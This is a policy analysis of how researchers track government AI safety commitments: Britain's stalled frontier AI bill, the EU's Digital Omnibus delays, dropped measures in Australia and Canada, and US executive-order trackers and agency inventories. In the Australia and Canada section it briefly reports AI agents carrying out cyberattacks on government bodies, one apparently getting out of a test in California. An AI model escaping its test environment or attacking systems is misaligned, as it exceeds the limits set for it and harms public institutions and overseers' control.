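- On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".
- On 28 September a Foreign Office minister told the House of Lords that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This was the Conservative policy that Labour had promised to go beyond.
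- At Labour's conference, in remarks that Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".
- On 12 October he said in a speech, published as Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*: "We will legislate wherever necessary."

These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a minister can refuse pointless bills and still promise necessary ones. But Narayan did not say what would make a law necessary, so the October speech added nothing that anyone could check.

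Narayan argued at the conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control. He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the legal position. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owner, and a developer who buys licences may train whatever it likes. More basically, Labour's promise was about the companies that develop the most powerful models, and most of those companies train them abroad and sell them in Britain, so even a real ban on training in Britain would not affect those models.

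On 18 November Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which finds that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and lists ten gaps. The government cannot demand access to a model before its release. Developers have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a dangerous deployment. The AI Security Institute tests models only with the companies' permission. Most of the committee's members, including Byrne, belong to the governing party.

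On 30 November, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before an AI bill. He conceded to the Liaison Committee, Business Quarter reported, that the cyber security bill now before Parliament does not fully deal with AI. He was also more precise about the Manchester Compact than his office's written statement, and aimed for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027.

The current Parliament must dissolve by July 2029. If ministers wait for the compact before they introduce a bill, they will have less than 20 months to draft, consult on and pass it, even if the G20 agrees on time.

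A week later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 7 December 2026). Burnham had put a British law second, but Reynolds's reasoning implies that there should be no separate British law at all.

The most accurate entry for this manifesto promise is "silence" until 30 November 2026 and "delay" since then, with no bill, no date and a cabinet minister arguing against the idea. "Revoked" would be wrong because no minister has withdrawn the promise, and "in progress" would overstate what the government has done. The final verdict has to wait for the end of the Parliament. The same sentence of the manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which the government has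 done, so a coder who treated the sentence as a single promise would have to record it as half kept.

### Delay and weakening: the EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU's promises on AI are in a law that sets dates for them, so delaying them required another law. The AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and most of its rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the Council and Parliament adopted them in 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable.

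| Obligation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk AI in listed areas, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one "sandbox" per country, where firms can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

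Outside trackers should use the date printed on the regulation itself, because sources disagree about when the text was adopted. The Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026, while *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) dates Parliament's adoption to June.

The main official reason was a shortage of technical standards. The AI Act sets general requirements, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into detailed specifications. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to have complied. Without standards, companies would have had to obey the law without the recognised means of showing that they did.

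There was a real shortage of standards. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date and then a second one, in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. The regulation was also a response to member states being slow to set up their own supervision of the Act. The companies that gained time had caused neither problem, since both lay with those who were meant to put the law into practice.

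The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose AI models, which are the ones that cover frontier developers. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A tracker with a single row for "the AI Act" would therefore wrongly show them as delayed.

The regulation weakened some duties and added others. It simplified obligations for smaller organisations but also banned AI uses such as making intimate deepfakes without consent and generating child sexual abuse material, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

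Delaying a law can also permanently exempt some of the systems it was meant to cover. Under the original Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules took effect would be exempt unless their makers later changed the design significantly. The Commission proposed delaying both the start date and this cut-off by 16 months. A hiring system that went on sale in early 2027 would then be exempt for as long as its design stayed much the same, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start.

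Raposo objects from the opposite side. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus left those demands largely as they were and "only bought (itself) more time". People who want a stricter law and people who want a looser one can agree that a postponement doesn't settle whether the rules are any good. It does set a new date, but if most of the standards are still missing in the summer of 2027, monitors should expect another request for more time.

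### Abandonment: Australia and Canada

Governments can also abandon a measure before it becomes law. They usually say nothing at first, and outsiders realise they have dropped the measure only when they publish a plan with a different one in it.

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. The Act would have required the people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm, with large fines for violations. MPs were still reviewing the bill in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was resigning, had Parliament's session ended and all unfinished government bills lapsed. No minister had decided against the AI Act in particular, and the next government was free to reintroduce it.

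The Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney and chose not to revive Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That June, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada had been putting too much weight on warnings and regulation and would concentrate more on the economic benefits of AI. The voluntary code for companies that develop generative AI, which the government had published in 2023 as a stopgap until the Act came into force, remained in place after the bill died.

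Australia's promise was weaker. On 5 September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, published a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge decisions. A strict coder would classify this as a proposal rather than a promise, because the government was consulting and had not undertaken to legislate. But the consultation was mainly about how to make the guardrails compulsory, whether through existing laws, a new framework law or a dedicated AI Act, so readers could reasonably expect that some version would follow.

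Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. The National AI Plan of December 2025 then relied on existing laws and regulators, together with a new AI safety institute, instead of the ten guardrails. The government could cite the commission's report as a reason for the change, but the plan states only the new policy, so a reader has to know about the 2024 paper to see what is missing.

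Both governments changed course before the incidents of autumn 2026, when, according to Breese, reports were growing of AI agents from American companies carrying out cyberattacks on government bodies, including in Australia and Canada. The incidents don't prove that either measure would have helped. Australia's guardrails were mostly for AI in high-risk settings, which may not include an agent that gets out of a test in California. But a government that gave up a measure because existing law seemed adequate now has a reason to reconsider.

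### When a government may change its mind

Ministers who let a promise lapse often say that circumstances changed, and sometimes this is a good defence. Voters can choose a different policy, and a government that learns a rule would do more harm than good should drop it.

The defence based on elections is strongest for Trump, because his party promised to repeal the order, he won, and he repealed it on his first day. The repeal counts as a kept promise in a record of Republican election pledges and as a revocation in a record of US government safety measures, so the entry has to make clear whose promise it is. The mandate may have been thin, since CPO Magazine suspects that most voters never noticed the pledge. But voters overlook most of what is in party platforms, and this pledge was public.

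A change of governing party does not explain the lapses in the other three countries well. Labour proposed the British law, and Labour ministers later began arguing against it. The Australian Labor Party proposed the guardrails and replaced them after its own re-election, and the Canadian Liberals did much the same with their Act. Burnham became prime minister without a general election, relying on the majority Labour had won with its 2024 manifesto. A new leader can have new priorities, but voters in these countries had not chosen another party's policy.

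The EU has a stronger case that new evidence justified its delay. The standards bodies missed their deadlines after the Act became law, and the missing standards directly affected whether companies could comply. Critics can still argue that the Commission should have foreseen this, or that a 16-month delay was too long.

In Britain the evidence since 2024 has mostly strengthened the case for a law. Burnham read the Liaison Committee part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" but called this highly uncertain. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published that evening, includes a transcript of both statements and a link to the letter, so the government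 did keep its promise to release it.

Reynolds's argument that companies might withhold their newest models from a country with strict rules is serious but not new. Ritchie and colleagues discussed the danger in 2025 and thought Britain could limit it by building on safety practices that companies had already adopted. The US attitude has changed since then. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in AI, hours before Burnham called there for a single set of global principles, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. American hostility is a reason for caution about a British law, but it is a stronger reason to doubt the Manchester Compact, because the G20 can't adopt the compact without Trump's agreement, whereas Parliament can pass a law without it. Waiting for the compact therefore makes the domestic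 promise depend on an agreement that is less likely than the law itself.

Outsiders can more easily examine and challenge a reversal that has been announced. Trump's revocation has a text, a date and a signature, and critics could start disputing it that evening. The Digital Omnibus has all of these, along with reasons and new deadlines. To work out what happened to the British promise, a researcher has to piece together a letter, an answer in the Lords, a remark at a party conference, a speech, a committee hearing and a BBC interview. The government has not said in any single document that its policy has changed, and a minister could still claim, without lying, that the promise stands.

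A government therefore risks least when it lets a promise lapse without announcing it. In December 2026, neither Britain nor the US has a national law that gives frontier developers a standing duty to hand over their test results, but a monitor who counted only revocations would rate Britain well above the US.

The best remedy is to ask a question that is hard to answer vaguely. Byrne's committee wrote to Narayan in September about the government's approach to AI regulation, and was told that everything was under consideration. A narrower question would be whether the government still intends to introduce, before the next election, the binding regulation it promised in 2024. If the answer is no, ministers have announced a reversal and have to defend it. If they won't say, the researcher at least has a dated record of their refusal.

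## Checking orders and plans line by line

A single executive order can give more than a hundred instructions to dozens of agencies. Officials may carry out some on time, some late and others never, and questioning one minister won't establish the status of them all. Researchers therefore keep an implementation tracker, a public table that lists each required action with its deadline, the body responsible and its status. They have tracked three sets of American AI policies this way: two orders and a law from 2019 and 2020, Biden's executive order 14110, and the AI Action Plan that Trump's White House published in July 2025.

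### Building the table

The first step is to find the verbs that give instructions, such as "shall publish", "shall review" or "shall consider". *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) gives each instruction its own row in a table and records who had to do what and by when, much as a coder does for a minister's pledge. It also records the type of requirement and its status.

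Researchers checking orders and plans line by line sorted the requirements into three types. A time-boxed requirement has a date, such as a report within 90 days. An open-ended requirement asks for a specific product or result but sets no date. An ongoing requirement tells agencies to keep pursuing or considering something, and often yields no product. The type largely determines what evidence a researcher can find, because a researcher can check whether a required report is on a website, but an agency can "consider" a policy without leaving any trace.

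Colleagues at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI applied the same method to Biden's order within weeks of its signing. Their *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements, assigned to more than 50 federal bodies. Of the requirements, 72% had deadlines, nearly all within a year. In the order's section on safety, 90% had deadlines. The researchers classified 23 of the 150 as dealing with safety testing, critical infrastructure and cyber security, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

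Stanford HAI kept the tracker as a public spreadsheet with three status columns, which recorded what the White House said, what the responsible agency said, and what an outsider could verify. Four rows from the last version, from June 2024, show how much the three could differ.

| Task | Due | White House | Agency | Stanford's researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers of powerful models report to the government | 28 January 2024 | Implemented | Implemented / in progress | In progress |
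| Assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure | 28 January 2024 | Implemented | Implemented | In progress |
| Report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction | 27 April 2024 | Implemented | Implemented | Implemented |
| Consider new criteria for a list of skills used in visa decisions | 27 February 2024 | Implemented | No statement | Not verifiably implemented |

Because the columns are separate, readers who trust the White House more than the researchers do can still use the table. The government's claim also stays on record in case later evidence contradicts it.

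### Forty-five requirements from 2019 and 2020

Lawrence and colleagues studied Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI, his December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. All three mostly aim to promote AI research and help agencies use AI well, so the study is better evidence about whether agencies follow instructions about AI than about safety.

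By 23 November 2022, the researchers' cut-off date, they could confirm that agencies had carried out 12 of the 45 requirements, or 27%. They marked seven as not implemented and 26 as unknown. These totals come from the tables in the paper's appendix. The abstract gives the looser figure of "fewer than 40 percent", the main text has 11 instead of 12, and the summary table has two column headings swapped, which makes the implemented share look like 16%.

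The figure is low even though the researchers resolved ambiguities in the agencies' favour and counted late work as done. The White House budget office, for example, got full credit for guidance on regulating AI that it issued about 16 months late.

That guidance required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI by May 2021. To find the plans, the researchers searched for each agency's in four ways:

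- They visited the address on the agency's website where the guidance said the plan should be.
- They typed the agency's name and a fixed set of words into Google.
- They searched for the same words on the agency's own website.
- They looked through the publications library on AI.gov, the government's AI website.

A plan counted if any of the four searches found it. The searches imitate what a member of the public might try, and another team can repeat them. They found plans from five of 41 agencies.

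The researchers used fixed searches only for these plans and for agencies' inventories of their own AI systems. For most of the 45 requirements, the paper gives rules for judging evidence but no standard way of looking for it, so a different team might have classified some of the 26 unknowns differently. The 41 is also an estimate, because there was no public list of agencies that had to produce a plan, and a member of the responsible White House committee did not reply when the researchers asked. If some of the 41 did not have to produce one, compliance was better than it looks.

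The study also provides evidence on whether deadlines help. *By the Numbers* reports that researchers could verify dated tasks in the earlier orders at a "considerably higher rate" than undated ones, but its appendix supports a weaker claim. In the two executive orders, agencies had verifiably carried out seven of 22 dated requirements (32%) and four of 17 undated ones (24%). Agencies met none of the Act's four dated requirements, so across all 45 requirements the rates are practically equal, at 27% for dated and 26% for undated.

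Deadlines made it easier to establish that an agency had failed. All seven requirements that the researchers marked "not implemented" had deadlines. They marked every requirement without a deadline as either implemented or unknown, because an agency with no deadline can always say it is still working on the task.

### Biden's order and the White House fact sheets

At the end of April 2024, 180 days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House announced in a fact sheet that agencies had completed every task due by then. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* counted 69 such tasks. It confirmed that 49 (71%) had been implemented, found 11 (16%) in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other nine (13%).

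They marked a task as implemented only if they found sufficient public evidence separate from the White House fact sheets, such as a published document, an agency announcement or a press report. The basic reason was that the fact sheets contained the claims being tested, so they couldn't be used to confirm those claims. The fact sheets also had more specific faults.

Outsiders could find no evidence for some entries. The White House said the Department of Transportation had set up a "Cross-Modal Executive Working Group" on AI, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) reports no trace of the group outside the fact sheet. Other entries described activities the order did not require.

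The blanket claim also went beyond the details given to support it. The order gave the Defense Department 180 days to complete a trial of AI for finding weaknesses in government software, but the fact sheet said only that the department had "made progress on a pilot". The researchers found no White House statement on three immigration tasks that were also due by then.

The researchers' rule was less strict than it sounds, because it accepted an agency's claim that a task was done, though not the White House's. They counted one task as implemented after the Department of Homeland Security sent the president a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction and released selected findings in its own fact sheet. Agencies are part of the same government as the White House and have the same interest in appearing to meet deadlines. Their announcements are still somewhat better evidence, since they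 usually name a document or an office that a journalist or legislator can ask about.

Tasks that began with "consider" were hard to assess under any rule. The order required the State Department to consider three changes to its visa programmes by February 2024. The department launched a trial of one, visa renewal inside the US, and the researchers marked that task as implemented. They could not verify the other two. The department may have satisfied the order by considering both changes and deciding against them, but outsiders cannot distinguish that from doing nothing.

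The order's safety section had 12 tasks due in the first 180 days. The researchers marked seven as implemented, five as in progress and none as unverifiable. In the June 2024 version, at least five of the tasks marked unverifiable concerned visas and immigration, so the nine unverified tasks should not be read as nine missing safety measures.

However, the five in progress included some of the most important, among them the duties to report on powerful models and on large computing clusters. The Commerce Department said it had begun using its legal powers to require reports, but it did not disclose which companies had to comply. "In progress" was a fair label, though it could describe anything from a few letters to a working system of oversight.

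The success rate also depends on whether tasks in progress are counted. After 90 days the White House claimed to have completed 21 tasks that were due, and the researchers found 11 implemented, eight in progress and two unverifiable. At the time they described this as a 90% success rate, which includes the tasks in progress. Stanford HAI's later overview, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, gives 52% for the same 21 tasks because it counts only those implemented. Both figures are correct. On the stricter count, compliance rose from 52% at 90 days to 71% at 180 days, but a reader who compared the 90% with the 71% would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

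### The AI Action Plan at 7% or 68%

IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, describes the Action Plan as advisory. Most of the plan concerns promoting AI through faster permits for data centres, federal purchasing, exports and the removal of regulations, so an agency that carried out every line would do more for the AI industry than for safety.

The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, audited the plan a year later. Its *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) divides the plan into 103 recommendations and gives their status on 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Another nine were in progress, and 33 were not publicly verifiable. The plan's success rate varies widely depending on how these four categories are counted.

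| What counts as success | Recommendations | Share of 103 |
|---|---|---|
| A completed public output | 7 | 7% |
| Completed or partly implemented | 61 | 59% |
| Completed, partly implemented or in progress | 70 | 68% |

Applying the Toronto researchers' scale for G7 promises to the plan gives another figure, 37%. The seven get full marks, partial work gets the middle score, and items with no evidence get the lowest.

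The Wilson Center emphasises that most of the recommendations have made progress, which is true on either of the broader counts. A critic could say just as accurately that the government had finished 7% of its plan. Neither figure means much without the other, and full completion is a harsh standard after 13 months for recommendations that involve building power lines. The boundary between categories also matters a great deal because more than half the items are "partly implemented", a label that can cover both a nearly finished programme and a request for comments.

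Even the total of 103 depends on how one divides the text, and this choice affects the percentage, as it does with the G7 promises. GovCIO's *One Year Later*, a trade press article on the same plan, counts "more than 90" policy actions.

A reader interested in safety should ignore the totals and look at a small group of items:

- **Testing.** CAISI, the American testing institute, has published evaluations of several models, including one with its British counterpart. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results in their decisions.
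- **Biosecurity.** The plan called for stronger enforcement of the checks that sellers of made-to-order DNA run on their customers and orders, and for a way for sellers to warn each other about suspicious customers. The Wilson Center found neither, though it allows that some work may be secret.
- **Security of AI data centres.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology has issued a first draft of an analysis of threats, with basic recommendations.
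- **National security.** Two presidential memoranda deal with access to advanced models, high-security computing and the protection of national security systems. These are instructions to agencies, so each would need a tracker of its own.
- **Understanding how models work.** The plan proposed a partnership between the Pentagon's research agency, CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The think tank AEI called the proposals modest given the risks, and the Wilson Center's commentary does not mention them.

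On this evidence, the administration has done the most on testing and, at least in public, the least on screening DNA orders. Officials wrote the current screening framework under Biden's executive order 14110, and Stanford's researchers recorded its release in April 2024. The framework still applies to federally funded research, although the order has been revoked.

This continuity makes it hard to say what the Action Plan itself achieved. The Wilson Center cites as evidence of progress a national programme that gives researchers access to computing power, but the National Science Foundation had launched it in January 2024 under Biden's order. It also cites the use of federal land for data centres, although it notes that the Energy Department had identified 16 possible sites three months before the plan came out. A status column shows whether something exists, so a researcher who wants to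 credit a plan with it also has to check when the work began.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also has a more limited tracker of the Action Plan. It lists who is responsible for each provision, who supports them and what type of action the plan calls for, but its description mentions no column for status (CSET, 2025). *The Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (Kinoshita, Koslosky and Baker, 2024) lists responsible agencies and deadlines for Biden's order.

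Legislators can use tables like CSET's to see whom to ask and about what. These tables go out of date more slowly than progress trackers, because an agency's responsibilities change much less often than its progress. But they aren't enough on their own to show that an agency failed, and they can contain errors. CSET dates the plan's release to 31 July 2025, while IAPP gives 23 July, so anyone calculating how late an agency is should take the dates from the original document.

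### Reading the gaps

For many tasks in all three studies, the researchers found too little evidence to tell whether agencies had completed them. Agencies may have done all of this work or none of it, so the result is best reported as a range. The lower end counts only confirmed tasks, and the upper end also counts every task the researchers could not verify.

| Study | Tasks | Confirmed as done | Upper limit |
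|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues, November 2022 | 45 | 12 (27%) | 38 (84%) |
| Stanford HAI, tasks due at 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) | 58 (84%) |
| Wilson Center, August 2026 | 103 | 7 (7%) | 40 (39%) |

The tasks differ too much for the rows to measure how well the three administrations performed. The deadlines for all 69 tasks in Stanford's count had passed, while many of the Action Plan's recommendations will take years. The width of each range is more informative, because it indicates how much the public record leaves uncertain. The range is narrowest for Biden's order, which had clear tasks and dates. The White House also reported on them regularly, although its fact sheets had faults.

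When a task required an agency to publish something, the lack of a public record is evidence that the agency failed. Agencies had to post their plans for regulating AI where the public could find them, so if four searches didn't find a plan, it was either missing or badly published, and both are failures. If the task was to brief the president in private, the lack of a public record is almost no evidence of failure. Stanford's spreadsheet has a column for tasks that required public reports or consultation. Every tracker should have one so that readers can tell these cases apart.

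Secrecy is most common in the work that matters most for safety. Stanford's researchers accepted that the government had good reasons not to publish its assessments of AI risks to power grids and other infrastructure. They noted that even a list of the agencies that hadn't finished could be sensitive, because it might reveal which were unprepared. The problem is worse for Trump's order 14409, because its central task is a classified benchmark that no outside tracker could check.

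Trackers also favour outputs, which are easy to record. The Department of Energy satisfied the requirement to publish a plan for regulating AI by posting one with "None" under every heading. It counts the same as the plan from the Department of Health and Human Services, which identified 11 relevant laws and four planned regulatory actions. Lawrence and colleagues warn that if agencies start working to satisfy the tracker, its measures will no longer reliably show whether they are prepared. The Wilson Center found the same imbalance in the Action Plan, where departments have the strongest record on recommendations they can meet by issuing a document.

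Giving each row the same weight further distorts the score. In Biden's order, 21 of the 150 rows covered recruiting and keeping AI specialists in government, while only one covered developers' duty to report their safety tests. An administration could have dropped that duty and still scored 99%. Lawrence and colleagues concede that provisions are not equally important and publish every row so that readers can apply their own weights. Someone who cares about safety might do better to choose the ten most important rows before looking at the results, and report on those.

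Trackers often go out of date before the order they follow ends. Stanford's researchers formally ended their tracker when Trump revoked the order, but they had last updated the statuses seven months earlier, on 18 June 2024, so they never recorded whether agencies met the many deadlines that fell that July. The spreadsheet still lists as "in progress" both the guide to generative AI risks, which is finished, and the reporting duty on developers, which is defunct. It would be better to update a tracker one last time when an order ends, adding "revoked" as a status and noting which outputs survived.

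Keeping a tracker up to date takes a lot of work, since somebody has to keep revisiting dozens of government websites, but software can do part of the job. In Australia, the APS AI Tracker saves copies of agencies' public statements on their use of AI and has an AI model describe what changed. In September 2026, its *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* page recorded that the department had disclosed the appointment of a chief AI officer. The new statement was dated 1 May, four months earlier. Either the department posted it late or the software detected it late, so a tracker needs to log both the date on a document and the date it was found.

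The Wilson Center would shift some of the work to the government by having Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. Britain has tried something similar with its plan to promote AI. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report says that ministers had met their commitments on 38 of 50 actions after a year, and a public dashboard gives details on each. But MLex's report on the technology minister's announcement, *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026), noted that it was unclear whether the total included tasks for regulators, such as increasing their expertise. A government's own table saves outsiders the work of finding its claims, but to check them they still need a link to evidence in every row and a definition of "met" that ministers set in advance.

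## Duties to report and public registers

Researchers who track an order or a plan have to find the evidence themselves. A duty to report shifts that work to the agency, which must file certain information by a certain date, and a public register gathers the filings in one place. US federal agencies have had such a duty since December 2020, when an executive order required them to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The inventories cover the government's own chatbots, forecasting tools and fraud detectors. They are good evidence of how agencies treat a duty to report on AI, although they don't address the dangers of frontier models.

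### What a reporting duty has to settle

The White House budget office (OMB) writes the rules for the inventories. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) answers most of the questions that any reporting duty raises.

| Question | Rule for the 2025 inventories |
|---|---|
| Who reports? | Every federal agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies |
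| On what? | Each use of AI that is in preparation, on trial, in operation or newly retired |
| To whom, and when? | To OMB by 22 December 2025 and to the public by 28 January 2026 |
| In what form? | A file that software can read, at a standard address on the agency's website |
| What is exempt? | National security systems and most basic and applied research |
| What if the agency uses no AI? | It must tell OMB and post a notice |
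| What if it files nothing? | The guidance names no penalty |

The rules on secrecy are well drafted. An agency may keep an entry out of the public inventory if, for example, freedom of information law would let it withhold the details, but it must publish whatever parts of the entry it can. It may not withhold anything just to avoid embarrassment. Officials can also waive a safeguard for a risky use of AI. If they keep that use secret, they must still publish the number of such cases, so outsiders at least know how many there are. The same approach would suit secret safety tests, since the US government could publish how many models it had assessed under Trump's order 14409 without releasing anything about the classified benchmark.

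The government did not publish its guidance for agencies' annual inventories of AI uses. Earlier administrations' instructions were online, but as agencies began to file in the winter of 2025–26, the only public copy was one reporters had obtained, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The first version set 2 December as the deadline for publication. The Office of Management and Budget then moved it to 28 January because of a 43-day government shutdown. Anyone who found an agency's page empty in early January would have needed the right version of the leaked document to know whether the agency was late.

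### Missing inventories and late plans

The first inventories were due by March 2022. That autumn, for their study of 45 AI requirements, Lawrence and colleagues looked for inventories at 220 agencies and found none for 168 (76%). Nobody had told agencies without AI to report that they had none, so many of the 168 may have had nothing to list. The researchers then checked 49 agencies that an earlier federal survey had found using AI, and 23 of them (47%) had published no inventory. The paper's finding that nearly half of agencies failed to comply is based on these 49 agencies, not the full 220.

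The housing department, by contrast, had posted a statement that it had no relevant uses of AI, although the survey had found at least one. The department may have been right, since the survey was three years old and the project could have ended. But its statement gave journalists and legislators a specific claim to challenge, which an agency that posted nothing did not.

The U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* (2022), enacted in December of that year, directs OMB to require the inventories for five years, so the requirement will expire around the beginning of 2028 unless Congress renews it. The inventories would then depend mainly on the 2020 order and OMB's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), both of which a president can cancel. The memo keeps the duty and applies it to independent regulators,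 which the 2020 order had exempted.

Agencies did much better with another reporting duty in 2024. OMB required them to publish either a plan for complying with its new AI rules or a written statement that they did not use AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 19 of the 24 major agencies met the deadline and the other five published within several weeks of it. Among 11 other large agencies, three were on time, three were a few weeks late, and five had published nothing by 20 October 2024.

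Together that makes 30 of 35, or 86%, compared with 12% for the AI regulation plans that agencies owed in 2021. The comparison makes the later effort look somewhat better than it was, because it leaves out the small agencies. Across all 266 agencies in the study, only 55 had published a plan or a statement, though a parent department's plan may have covered some of the rest. The improvement among the big agencies is still large. Stanford HAI credits much of it to White House leadership, and it presumably helped that agencies without AI now had something to file.

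Some plans filed on time lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that met the deadline, 25 reported having internal guidance on generative AI, 14 specified safeguards and oversight, and nine explained how the safeguards worked.

### What the 2025 inventories can and can't show

OMB published the combined inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI from 56 agencies, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024, but FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives an increase of nearly 70% from about 2,130. The 1,757 figure is probably an early count that lacked some agencies' lists, in which case the smaller increase is the better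 estimate.

Even the smaller increase comes partly from changes in reporting. NASA, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase, went from reporting 18 uses of AI to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had made no major change in its use of AI but had started to include research projects that it previously left out.

The most important entries for safety are the uses that agencies label "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects on people. Agencies had to bring these uses up to minimum standards by 3 April 2026 or stop them. Around that date, several agencies edited their inventories, and some removed the label from particular uses. High-impact uses make up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with about 16% of the 2024 inventory for the Biden administration's nearest equivalent category.

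Part of the difference may come from a new category of 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Adding them back would raise the share to about 15%. Many agencies justified this by arguing that AI was not the "principal basis" for what they did. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution thinks this test is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to establish whether AI was part of a decision at all.

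Friedler's test seems better for a public register. Officials nearly always combine an AI system's output with some human judgement, so an agency that wants to avoid the extra work can usually argue that the human judgement was the principal basis for the decision. The agency also decides for itself whether the label applies. The new category does at least leave a record of the 110 decisions, which a legislator can review one by one.

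An inventory can also omit a use of AI. GAO, Congress's audit office, found gaps in the 2022 inventories. In September 2026, an inspector general found that the Small Business Administration's inventory lacked a trial of AI for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Outsiders would have had trouble finding these omissions by reading the inventories alone.

### Britain's register of algorithms

The British counterpart is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form on which a public body describes an algorithmic tool, its purpose, who is responsible for it and how people oversee it. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly, so it leaves out much of the office software in the American inventories. The government introduced the form for voluntary use in November 2021. In February 2024 ministers announced that government departments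 would have to complete it, but they set no date for the first records.

That November, *The Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the announcement, and that the register held only nine records. None described the AI systems used in the welfare system, by the Home Office or by the police. By January 2025 the total had risen to 33, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which still thought it far too low.

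The records are public, so anyone can update that count. However, the count does not show what share of departments' tools is missing. Calculating that share would require each department to publish how many of the tools it uses fall within the rule, including any it has exempted. A minister could order this without a new law.

### When ministers mark their own work

No law requires Britain's government to report on its AI Opportunities Action Plan. In January 2026, ministers said 38 of 50 actions had been met, based on a dashboard from the prime minister's own data science team, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. The dashboard also records some failures. *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, notes that it lists work on reforming copyright rules for AI training as not yet begun.

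The progress report that came with the dashboard doesn't define "met". It says the government has met "our commitments" on the 38 actions. The 50 actions began as recommendations to the government, and BCS, the professional body for information technology, noted that ministers agreed only partly with some of them. The government may therefore have met its commitment on an action without doing everything that was recommended.

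The report describes the trials of AI tutors in schools in two ways that a coder would mark differently, which shows how much the missing definition matters. In a foreword, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote that the government had "launched world-leading trials". Later in the document, the UK government describes the trials as announced and promises to start seeking suppliers and partners for them by March 2026.

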